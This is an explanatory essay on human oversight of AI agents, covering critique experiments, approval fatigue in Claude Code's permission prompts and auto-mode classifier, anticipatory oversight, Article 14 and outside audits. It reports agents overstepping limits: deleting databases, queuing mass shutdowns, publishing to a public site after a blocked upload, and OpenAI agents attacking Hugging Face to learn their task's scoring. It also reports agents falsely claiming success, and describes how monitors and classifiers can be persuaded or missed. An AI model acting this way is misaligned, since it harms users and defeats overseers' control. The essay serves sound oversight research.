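Judging whether someone else's criticism of a long proof is fair may be easier than criticising the proof yourself. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether this pattern continues at further steps, such as a critique of a critique. They recruited 32 graduates, most of them experienced in labelling data, and used exam questions on which the AI models outscored them. A model answered each question more than once, compared its answers in critiques, and then wrote critiques of those critiques. The graduates read the material up to a given stage and gave their own answers.

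Unlike most of the other experiments, this one varied the capability gap by using a smaller and a larger version of the same model. At the stage where people compared two AI answers, the results were:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: AI alone | 46.1% | 63.3% |
| Maths: people judging its answers | 53.1% | 68.8% |
| English: AI alone | 52.3% | 65.6% |
| English: people judging its answers | 59.4% | 67.2% |

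People working alone scored 43.8% in maths and 34.4% in English, so reading the AI's answers helped them considerably. Their lead over the AI shrank with the larger model, from 7.0 to 5.5 points in maths and from 7.0 to 1.6 in English, as we would expect if the non-transfer argument is right. But the scores are consistent with 64 questions per test, in which case 1.6 points is a single question. The later stages also showed no steady trend. With the larger model, people judging critiques of critiques scored 71.9% in English but 65.6% in maths.

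Wen and colleagues also left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. This made sense for their purpose, since identical results leave little to compare. However, comparing a model's answers can't reveal a mistake it makes every time.

### Mistakes that reviewers share

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such mistakes could cause careful human review to fail. The four researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which AI agents do alignment research and help assess whether the next model is safe. They assume that no agent is sabotaging the work. The danger they describe comes from tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a model's behaviour after release.

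They argue that the errors left after training on human approval will be concentrated where reviewers are weakest, and that agents may also make mistakes no person would think to look for. In one example, an agent designs a test for hidden scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

The other part concerns correlation. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a model is safe. If they all rely on one false assumption, they can all be wrong together. Let *q* be the chance that the shared assumption is false and *e* the chance that a paper is wrong for some reason of its own. The chance that all *n* papers are wrong is:

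`q + (1 − q) × eⁿ`

With invented values of 5% for *q* and 20% for *e*, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in twenty. Someone who overlooked the shared assumption would put it at about one in ten million. Adding more papers of the same kind would hardly lower the one-in-twenty chance.

The same problem limits the remedies in the experiments above. Among the fact-checkers with quotations, majority voting raised accuracy on hard sentences from 75.1% to 84.5%. Five raters who were each 75.1% accurate and made fully independent mistakes would have reached about 90%, so the fact-checkers' mistakes seem to have overlapped. Wen and colleagues report a starker case, in which an AI critic compared two answers. The critic ended up with the right answer 55.5% of the time when one of the two was right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong.

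Bowkis and colleagues rely on argument rather than measurement, and the strength of their argument depends on the task. They accept that human research also contains undetected errors, and that most fields correct them through further work. But they worry that alignment researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to find out whether they were wrong. The argument is weaker for a patch to booking software, because a failure is usually visible and the company can reverse the change.

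Bowkis and colleagues also doubt existing forms of scalable oversight. Breaking a hard question into easier parts still leaves some parts that need judgement, and somebody has to combine the answers while allowing for errors the answers share. They still see a use for present-day experiments, and propose a form of sandwiching for these vaguer tasks, as well as asking people and agents to reproduce research finished after the agents' training data ends. Both proposals rely on a method carrying over to stronger models, even though they expect that current error rates and some current techniques won't.

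### Widening the gap on purpose

An experiment with one group of people and one model can't show how oversight changes as models get stronger. A more useful experiment would test the same people with several models of increasing strength, and the questions would need to get harder too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, including debate, in which the overseer's success rate fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger. Recchia and colleagues note that judges in the debate game did no worse against stronger debaters, but the questions had not become any harder. A strong debater gains little from its extra ability if the question is easy enough for the judge.

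The errors should also come from models that have trained against the judges, for the reason given in the section on training signal. Under those conditions, the following results would count for or against transfer:

| Finding | For transfer | Against transfer |
|---|---|---|
| People improve on the AI's low-confidence verdicts | They still do so with each stronger AI, at a threshold fixed in advance | Their advantage on those items disappears, or most errors move to items the AI is confident about |
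| Seeing a supported verdict makes people defer to it | They accept more wrong answers with the verdict than without it at every gap | The difference disappears as the gap widens |
| Debate beats a single advocate | Its lead holds or grows as debaters improve and questions get harder | Judges choose the false side as often as the true one |
| Sandwiching identifies techniques that work | A technique chosen at a small gap works at a larger one on the first attempt | Techniques pass at one gap and fail at the next without warning |

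Findings can transfer to stronger models even when accuracy falls. If detection fell from 60% to 50% to 40% across three models, and researchers had predicted the last figure from the first two, they would have learned something that still held at a new gap in ability between people and models. A sudden, unpredicted collapse would be much worse, because success with today's systems would then give no warning of failure with the next.

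Planting errors may let researchers study a wider gap in ability between judges and models than they could if experts had to grade the work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide mistakes in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. The researchers would know where the mistakes were even if no reviewer could find them unaided. They would still have to show that planted mistakes resemble the ones an agent makes without being asked.

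## Approving, monitoring and halting actions at runtime

The engineer at the booking company doesn't need to write a better deletion command than the agent's. He needs to stop it from deleting records that aren't duplicates. For that he has to attend to the request, recognise the problem, have the power to stop the command, and act before the damage happens. If he fails at any stage, the intervention fails, so his chance of success is a product:

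`P(success) = P(attends) × P(recognises) × P(can act) × P(acts in time)`

Each term after the first assumes that the reviewer has completed the earlier steps. Suppose he reads one request in five. Even if he recognised every problem he read about and could stop every harmful command immediately, he would catch only 20% of them. Clearer explanations would raise that figure only if they led him to read more requests. An experiment that pays people to read every explanation may therefore find a benefit that he would not get at work.

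### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and identifies four conditions a person needs in order to do that.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its ranking and report the problem. Overseers lack causal power if the stop button is broken or nobody acts on their objections. *Epistemic access* is sufficient, though not necessarily complete, knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would change. *Self-control* is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through.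 Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. An overseer with *fitting intentions* wants to reduce the risk.

| Stage | Conditions it depends on most | How the engineer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attends | Self-control, fitting intentions | He is tired, or his manager rewards him for speed |
| Recognises the problem | Epistemic access | The screen calls the records duplicates and doesn't show them |
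| Has the power to act | Causal power | He refuses the command, and the agent deletes the records another way |
| Acts in time | Causal power, self-control | He presses stop after the deletion has finished |

Sterz and colleagues don't treat time as a separate condition, presumably because an overseer who is always too late has no causal power over the harm. Time deserves its own stage here because a faster system can make an overseer too late even if nothing about her has changed.

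Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. If so, a company can't make the engineer responsible for the agent just by putting his name on the approval screen. People seem to sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

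### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight mostly concern whether people can recognise problems and have the power to intervene. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

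Article 14 sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee and no maximum false-approval rate. A company could give an overseer a working stop button and training on automation bias, then assign them 1,000 requests a day. Whether that would be lawful depends on how courts interpret the requirements that oversight be effective and "commensurate with the risks".

These duties do not yet apply because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the amended text on EUR-Lex, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems in service before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay is partly because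 the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

The booking company's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its approval screen would remain the company's own choice.

### Attention and approval fatigue

Bainbridge's irony of automation is that operators lose practice as machines take over. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who rarely need to intervene also become passive, yet must be alert enough to step in when it matters. Sterz and colleagues note the related irony that organisations often adopt AI to improve on human decisions and then ask the same humans to check it.

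Coding agents provide unusually direct evidence about users' attention because the software records every approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97% by August 2026.

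A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect overseer will approve 97% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may often want something different rather than see a danger, but they are evidently reading the plans.

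Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, which is a false-approval rate of 86.4%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

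The same commands also went through auto mode, which replaces the human approver with a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and risky. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped only 943.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the experiment has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people might read prompts more carefully when their employer's data is at risk. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous prompt would appear. If the timing wasn't random, part of the fall from 17% to 5% could be due to hasty testers reaching their fiftieth prompt more often. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue can't be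 the main reason for the approvals, and most testers seem never to have treated the prompts as real decisions.

Data from actual use also suggest, though less firmly, that auto mode lets through fewer harmful actions than manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

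A second approver would add limited protection. If two people each approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, and their mistakes were independent, about 75% of those commands would still get both approvals. More could get through if each approver relied on the other to be careful.

A light workload doesn't guarantee interest either. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. They had to give feedback on only five conversations a week, but still found the task repetitive. A filter that let them choose what to read made it more stimulating, and sharing examples with colleagues gave them a sense of community. But they remained unsure whether their feedback mattered, because it changed the assistant only once during the study. The paper concludes that a better interface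 can't make up for this.

Findings about attention seem likely to transfer to the oversight of superhuman systems because the limits are those of the human reviewers. Reviewing the thirtieth request of the afternoon is no more interesting when the agent is more capable. A more reliable agent could make attention worse, because an engineer who hasn't seen a harmful request for months has little reason to expect one today. The percentages, like other measured levels, are less likely to transfer.

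### Recognising a harmful action

An overseer who reads a request carefully may still approve it because of automation bias. In a fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters showed this bias when they saw a wrong verdict along with the AI's reasoning.

Sterz and colleagues describe the overall record of human oversight as mixed. They cite studies in which people trusted themselves too much and overrode accurate output, and others in which operators caught a machine's errors.

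The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This result is discouraging, but it sets a high bar. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims of oversight. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the system together outperform either alone. The meta-analysis found that synergy is rare, but it did not establish whether people can achieve the two easier aims.

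Whether an overseer who lowers average accuracy is still worth having depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the engineer refuses, and *m* the share of harmless requests that he refuses by mistake. If *L* is the loss from a harmful action and *R* is the cost of a needless refusal, his refusals do more good than harm when:

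`h × c × L > (1 − h) × m × R`

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the reviewer refuses 14% of the harmful ones and 3% of the rest. His refusals are worthwhile if a harmful action does more than about 214 times as much damage as a needless refusal, not counting the time he spends reviewing. Deleting a live database probably meets that threshold, and renaming a file doesn't. One approval rule for every command is therefore hard to justify.

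The engineer has to recognise both what the command will do and whether anyone wanted that. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that an early version of its classifier had let through, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The distinction matters for whether oversight carries over to more capable agents, because the user would still know what she meant even if the agent were far better than her at programming.

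An engineer asked to approve a command may not know what it does. A superhuman agent could propose a long script whose effects no engineer could work out, and the agent's summary of it might be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Yin and colleagues on agents that invent tools or misreport what a tool returned, a problem that grew worse as developers improved the models' reasoning. At runtime, the argument that findings about oversight of current systems don't transfer to superhuman ones is strongest in these cases. A study in which engineers recognise today's bad commands is weak evidence that they would recognise a command that is bad for reasons they can't understand.

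Interface research may still help with this. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and found that including both the explanations and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. Human overseers may benefit from a similar approach, since the fact-checkers did better with quotations alone than with the AI's full argument. For example, the engineer's screen could list the records that a command would delete and leave out the agent's assurance that they are duplicates.

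### Stopping without understanding

The engineer needs good reason to believe a command is safe before he can responsibly approve it, but a doubt is enough to refuse it if waiting would do little harm. A simple alarm can raise that doubt, such as a program that counts the records a command would delete and pauses the agent if there are more than 50. The engineer doesn't need to know how the agent chose the records, and the count would be just as easy to read if the agent were superhuman.

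During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which the company's software runs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. The scale of the commands was enough to justify a pause, regardless of the agent's reasons.

An alarm works only when the harm shows up in something it measures. A patch that slightly favours some customers would not trigger an alarm that tracks deletions. Somebody also has to be willing to stop the work when the alarm goes off, and people are less willing if most alarms are false and each one delays a customer.

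The stop itself has to work. Halting a deletion halfway through may leave a database in a worse state than finishing it or never starting, so Article 14's mention of a safe state is important. A reliable backup would help the engineer more here than a better understanding of the agent. A system that could disable the alarm, continue on a computer outside the company's control or persuade the engineer that the alarm was faulty would deprive him of causal power, even if the decision to stop was simple. The claim that stopping needs little understanding therefore assumes that the system can still be stopped.

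A stop button also works only if there is time to press it. In the incident that Farrant reported, a coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. An engineer would have had nine seconds to notice the deletion, recognise the problem and press the button. When an action is fast and irreversible, a person must approve it beforehand or a program must block it. Faster agents will make this problem more common even if their commands are no harder to understand.

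### More requests than hours

Approving everything in advance soon becomes impossible. Suppose, as an illustration, that a company runs 20 agents, each of which raises 200 requests a day, and that a proper review takes 30 seconds:

`20 × 200 × 30 seconds = 120,000 seconds ≈ 33 hours of review a day`

Four people working eight-hour shifts without a break could not handle that many requests, and one engineer working alone would have about seven seconds for each. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating.

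The next table shows how an automated filter would change the figures for the same invented workload, treating all 4,000 requests as harmless. It uses error rates that Anthropic published for the early version of auto mode. The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, but the miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised.

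| What the engineer reviews | Harmless requests per day | Review time | Unauthorised actions the filter misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4,000 | 33 hours | No filter |
| Whatever a quick check flags | 340 | 2 hours 50 minutes | 6.6% |
| Whatever a slower second check still flags | 16 | 8 minutes | 17% |

With 16 requests a day, the engineer could spend half an hour on each, but he would never see what the filter misses. Anthropic described the 17% as arguably a step backwards for anyone who had carefully reviewed every action, but a large improvement for anyone who had turned the prompts off.

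Anthropic's product goes further and usually doesn't involve a person. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approvals. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which would include the booking company's deletion.

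Filters can improve. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, attacked auto mode with invented cases of agents misbehaving, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Auto mode's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. But at a constant miss rate, a filter misses more actions as agents do more work. These tests also don't show how a filter would cope with an agent more capable than the model running the filter.

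### Three objections to helping the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues would keep people involved but use their attention more sparingly. Their proposals include showing an engineer a batch of related changes at once, leaving mechanical checks to programs, enforcing breaks and having people regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest *canaries*, errors that a company plants in an agent's output to test whether the overseer notices them. Canaries measure the false-approval rate directly, and the company can repeat the test with each new agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance, and people whose managers count missed canaries may learn to spot canaries instead of real errors.

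One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues consider is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions within a plan already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's data suggest that users are adapting, but in the wrong direction, towards less oversight. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

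Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations can be wrong or can anchor people's judgement, and that no interface can prevent the fatigue of a long session. The objection seems stronger than they allow, since auto mode is a tool and did far better than the testers. But it did so by replacing people's judgement on individual actions, which helps little where that judgement is still needed.

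The last objection is that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability and that regulators require oversight now. They add that training on users' approval can't guarantee reliability, because users tend to reward agreeable answers. That is a good answer for present systems, but the case for approving each action would weaken if harmful requests became very rare. In the earlier calculation, if one request in 100,000 were harmful instead of one in 1,000, a harmful action would have to be about 21,000 times as bad as a needless refusal to justify the engineer's refusals. Only the most destructive actions would then need human approval.

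### Setting limits before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that deciding which actions need human review should become a central part of the overseer's job. Reviewing every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while looking for patterns afterwards can catch problems too late. In anticipatory oversight, the person in charge (the "principal") writes down the conditions under which the agent may act, lets it work, inspects what it did and revises the conditions.

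Baum and colleagues build on the work of Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated machinery. Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five functions: planning the task, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring its work, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to sustain and becomes less practical as the machine does more. Baum and colleagues therefore move most of the effort to planning and teaching before the agent starts, and to learning after it finishes. Monitoring and intervention remain, but mainly for situations the principal has identified in advance.

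Their main example is the Secretary Agent, which handles a research leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Suppose it declines several meetings in a week, each for a sensible reason, such as a slot that was already taken. Most of these meetings are with students, who tend to ask at short notice. The research leader considers supervising students one of her main duties and would object to the pattern, but she would have had no reason to object to any single refusal. Requiring her approval for each action would therefore not have helped, however attentive she was.

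Baum and colleagues call the principal's written conditions a *normative agenda*, and expect it to have four kinds of content. The booking company's agenda might look like this:

| Content | Example for the booking company |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Remove duplicate customer records |
| Authorisation boundaries | Mark suspected duplicates, but delete nothing from the live database |
| Considerations | Losing a real customer's record is worse than keeping a duplicate |
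| Escalation triggers | Ask an engineer if more than 50 records match, or if the latest backup is over a day old |

The considerations are needed because no list of rules can cover every case. A manager who delegates work to an employee can rely on shared experience and can ask whether the employee sees why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent offers no such assurance, so the principal has to make her reasons explicit. Even then, she will not foresee every exception. For example, the research leader's agent may be right to decline unsolicited requests from journalists in general, but wrong to decline one from a long-standing collaborator who also writes for a newspaper.

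Written conditions work only if something makes the agent follow them. Developers can train the agent to respond to them, build limits into its software or restrict it from outside. For instance, the booking company could withhold the password that allows deletion. Unlike training, that restriction would hold even if the agent misunderstood its instructions.

Auto mode already partly works this way. Users can specify which systems to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. But it mostly evaluates one action at a time, so it would probably miss the pattern in the research leader's calendar.

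### How advance limits fail

Baum and colleagues identify four ways in which anticipatory oversight can fail. In a *specification failure*, the principal leaves out something important or gets it wrong, as the research leader did by never mentioning students. Half of Claude Code's command-line users may have made a similar mistake with their permission rules. More capable agents could make such failures more common by finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. In another incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it.

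A *translation failure* occurs when the software can't turn the agenda into something the agent can use. The booking company might write that losing a real customer's record is worse than keeping a duplicate, but the software might reduce this to a fixed similarity score above which the agent deletes a record. In a *compliance failure*, the agent has usable instructions but doesn't follow them. Baum and colleagues cite a live test by Shapira and colleagues in which agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and reported tasks as complete when they weren't.

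An *inspection failure* occurs when nobody properly compares the agent's conduct with the agenda. The principal may skip the review, or the system may make it impossible, for example by producing more justifications than anyone could read. False reports of success also make inspection harder, unless the principal can check them against records that the agent didn't write.

Inspection is also better at finding some problems than others. Suppose an engineer inspects a random 2% of the 4,000 daily actions, or 80 of them. The chance that his sample includes at least one of *k* harmful actions is about:

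`1 − 0.98^k`

A reviewer who checks a random 2% of actions has a 2% chance of seeing a single harmful one. With 50 harmful actions, the chance of seeing at least one rises to about 64%, although he still has to recognise it as harmful. Sampling can reveal a repeated fault in time to change the agenda, but it will almost certainly miss a single disastrous deletion. The company has to prevent that with a boundary or an escalation trigger.

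Baum and colleagues argue that their approach can satisfy Article 14 because readable records help people monitor the system and escalation triggers alert them when to step in. They also acknowledge that the approach could create an illusion of control. A company can keep a detailed agenda and full inspection records without changing anything its agent does. Even an honest principal needs time to read the records and revise the agenda. Their account also covers only one principal at a time, not several people who share an agent or agents that negotiate with one another.

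Baum and colleagues' argument is philosophical rather than experimental, so it can't show how often anticipatory oversight would prevent harm. Some parts of it should also hold up better than others if the capability gap widens. The booking company can decide that losing a customer's record is unacceptable without understanding the agent, and lacking a password would restrain even a superhuman agent unless it found another way in. The engineer may be unable to predict that other way or recognise it in the records afterwards. Baum and colleagues conclude that if a high-risk agent can't be made to follow its agenda, or its principal can't inspect what it did, the company should postpone using it rather than accept weaker oversight.

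## Holding organisations to account after the fact

A company that finds problems in its agent's records can still carry on as before, but this is harder when an outsider can demand an explanation. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

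A forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliamentary committee or a professional body. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and an actor can agree to answer to a forum without any law requiring it. Openness alone isn't accountability, since someone who reads a company's safety report may have no way to ask a follow-up question. Institutional accountability is stricter because it requires an outside forum that can insist on an answer, so internal reviews such as Amazon's don't count.

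### What a reviewer would need after the outage

At the booking company, the reviewer represents the forum, the company is the actor, and the agent is neither. The agent can generate an account of the deletion, but the company has to answer for whether that account is true.

| Step | What the reviewer wants to know | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | What the agent deleted, and who allowed it | The database's own log of deletions, the agent's commands, and a copy of the approval screen as the engineer saw it |
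| Questions | Why the agent had access to live data, and why one approval was enough | A dated history of access settings, the company's risk assessment, and the number of requests the engineer handled that day |
| Judgement | Whether the company fell short of a standard it had to meet | The rules in force at the time, promises to customers, reports of near misses, and results of backup tests |
| Consequences | What penalty or order is appropriate, and whether the company complied | Customers' losses, earlier warnings, and later tests of the new controls |

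The most useful of these records are the ones the agent could not have written or changed. The agent's summary shows what the engineer read before he approved the command, but not what the command did. If the summary mentions 40 duplicates and the database's log lists 4,000 deletions, the reviewer has found a serious discrepancy without knowing how the agent chose what to delete.

A missing record can be just as informative. Nobody approved the nine-second deletion that Farrant reported, so a reviewer would ask who let the agent delete data without approval. For the AWS interruption, a dated history of access settings would show who gave the Kiro agent its permissions, but not whether that person should have expected the agent to delete its environment. The reviewer would have to judge that from earlier incidents and what the engineers knew.

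### Evidence from factories, accountants, airlines and hospitals

The non-transfer argument looks weak here because the reviewer is judging an organisation run by people, and researchers have long studied how organisations respond to outside review. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid those auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

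Financial auditors also seem to behave differently when someone may check their work. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

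In aviation, separate agencies share the work of holding companies to account. The US National Transportation Safety Board questions the people and companies involved in a crash and publishes its finding on the probable cause, but it can only recommend changes. The Federal Aviation Administration can require them. This arrangement stayed in place as aircraft moved from analogue instruments to computers that help to fly them. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but better engines, training and traffic control also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to investigators.

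The evidence from medicine is thinner. Ivers and colleagues (2012) reviewed trials in which health professionals received data on their own performance, and found that this feedback typically increased compliance with recommended practice by 4.3 percentage points. Flodgren and colleagues (2016) looked for studies of whether outside inspection improves hospitals and found only two that met their criteria.

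We can't use any of these figures to estimate how much an audit would improve an AI company, because measured levels are the findings least likely to transfer. The mechanism should transfer better, because it doesn't depend on what an organisation makes or which tools its staff use. Auditors report more honestly when someone may check their work, and perhaps also when the organisation under review doesn't control their income.

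An AI company's safety claims can also contain ordinary mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An outsider can find mistakes like these without understanding how the model works.

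METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone, but it accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reviewer can therefore show that a company has argued badly and still need technical evidence to decide whether the company is right, and the capability gap matters more for that decision.

### Making institutions justify the system

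Accountability can also begin before anyone uses a system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. He proposes shifting the burden from individual reviewers to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight will work. Its justification would then need public review and approval before the agency could go ahead.

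Under Green's proposal, uncertain evidence counts against the company that wants to use the agent. An ordinary oversight policy lets the booking company install an approval screen, cite the engineer's review as oversight and start work. Under Green's rule, the company would first have to show that engineers using that screen catch the agent's harmful commands at the pace they have to work. If nobody knows whether older findings apply to a new agent, the company hasn't met its burden of proof, so the non-transfer argument becomes a reason to withhold permission.

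Green wrote about governments, which owe the public an explanation in a way that a small software company does not. A regulator could still require similar evidence from private companies where the possible harm is serious. The rule doesn't remove the need for research on raters and engineers, since companies would need it to make their case.

### What outsiders could ask AI companies in 2026

Three cases from 2026 met Bovens's definition only in part. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*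 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

| Case | Explanation | Questions | Judgement | Consequences |
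|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's August investigation | Voluntary, within a scope OpenAI set | Interviews and requests for data | On the agents' behaviour | Publicity only |
| METR's October review | A written report, supplied voluntarily | Few, since the reviewers relied on the report | On Anthropic's argument | Publicity only |
| California's suit | The state can compel it | Yes, with a subpoena before the suit | Not yet | Requested but not yet imposed |

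For the August investigation, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed more at learning how a program would score their assigned task than at stealing the answers.

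Wijk and colleagues had a lot of access, but they were investigating the agents more than the company. Their seven questions included which models took part and whether the agents hid what they did. OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes were out of scope. On the same day, OpenAI published its own account, which the investigators had not seen. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), one of the account's main points was that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking Hugging Face. A regulator would want to know why OpenAI didn't know, but the seven questions did not cover this.

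OpenAI could also redact anything non-public. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings. A forum with legal powers would not need to rely on companies inviting it in.

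Jurkovic and colleagues had less material for the October review. They saw the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their own review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

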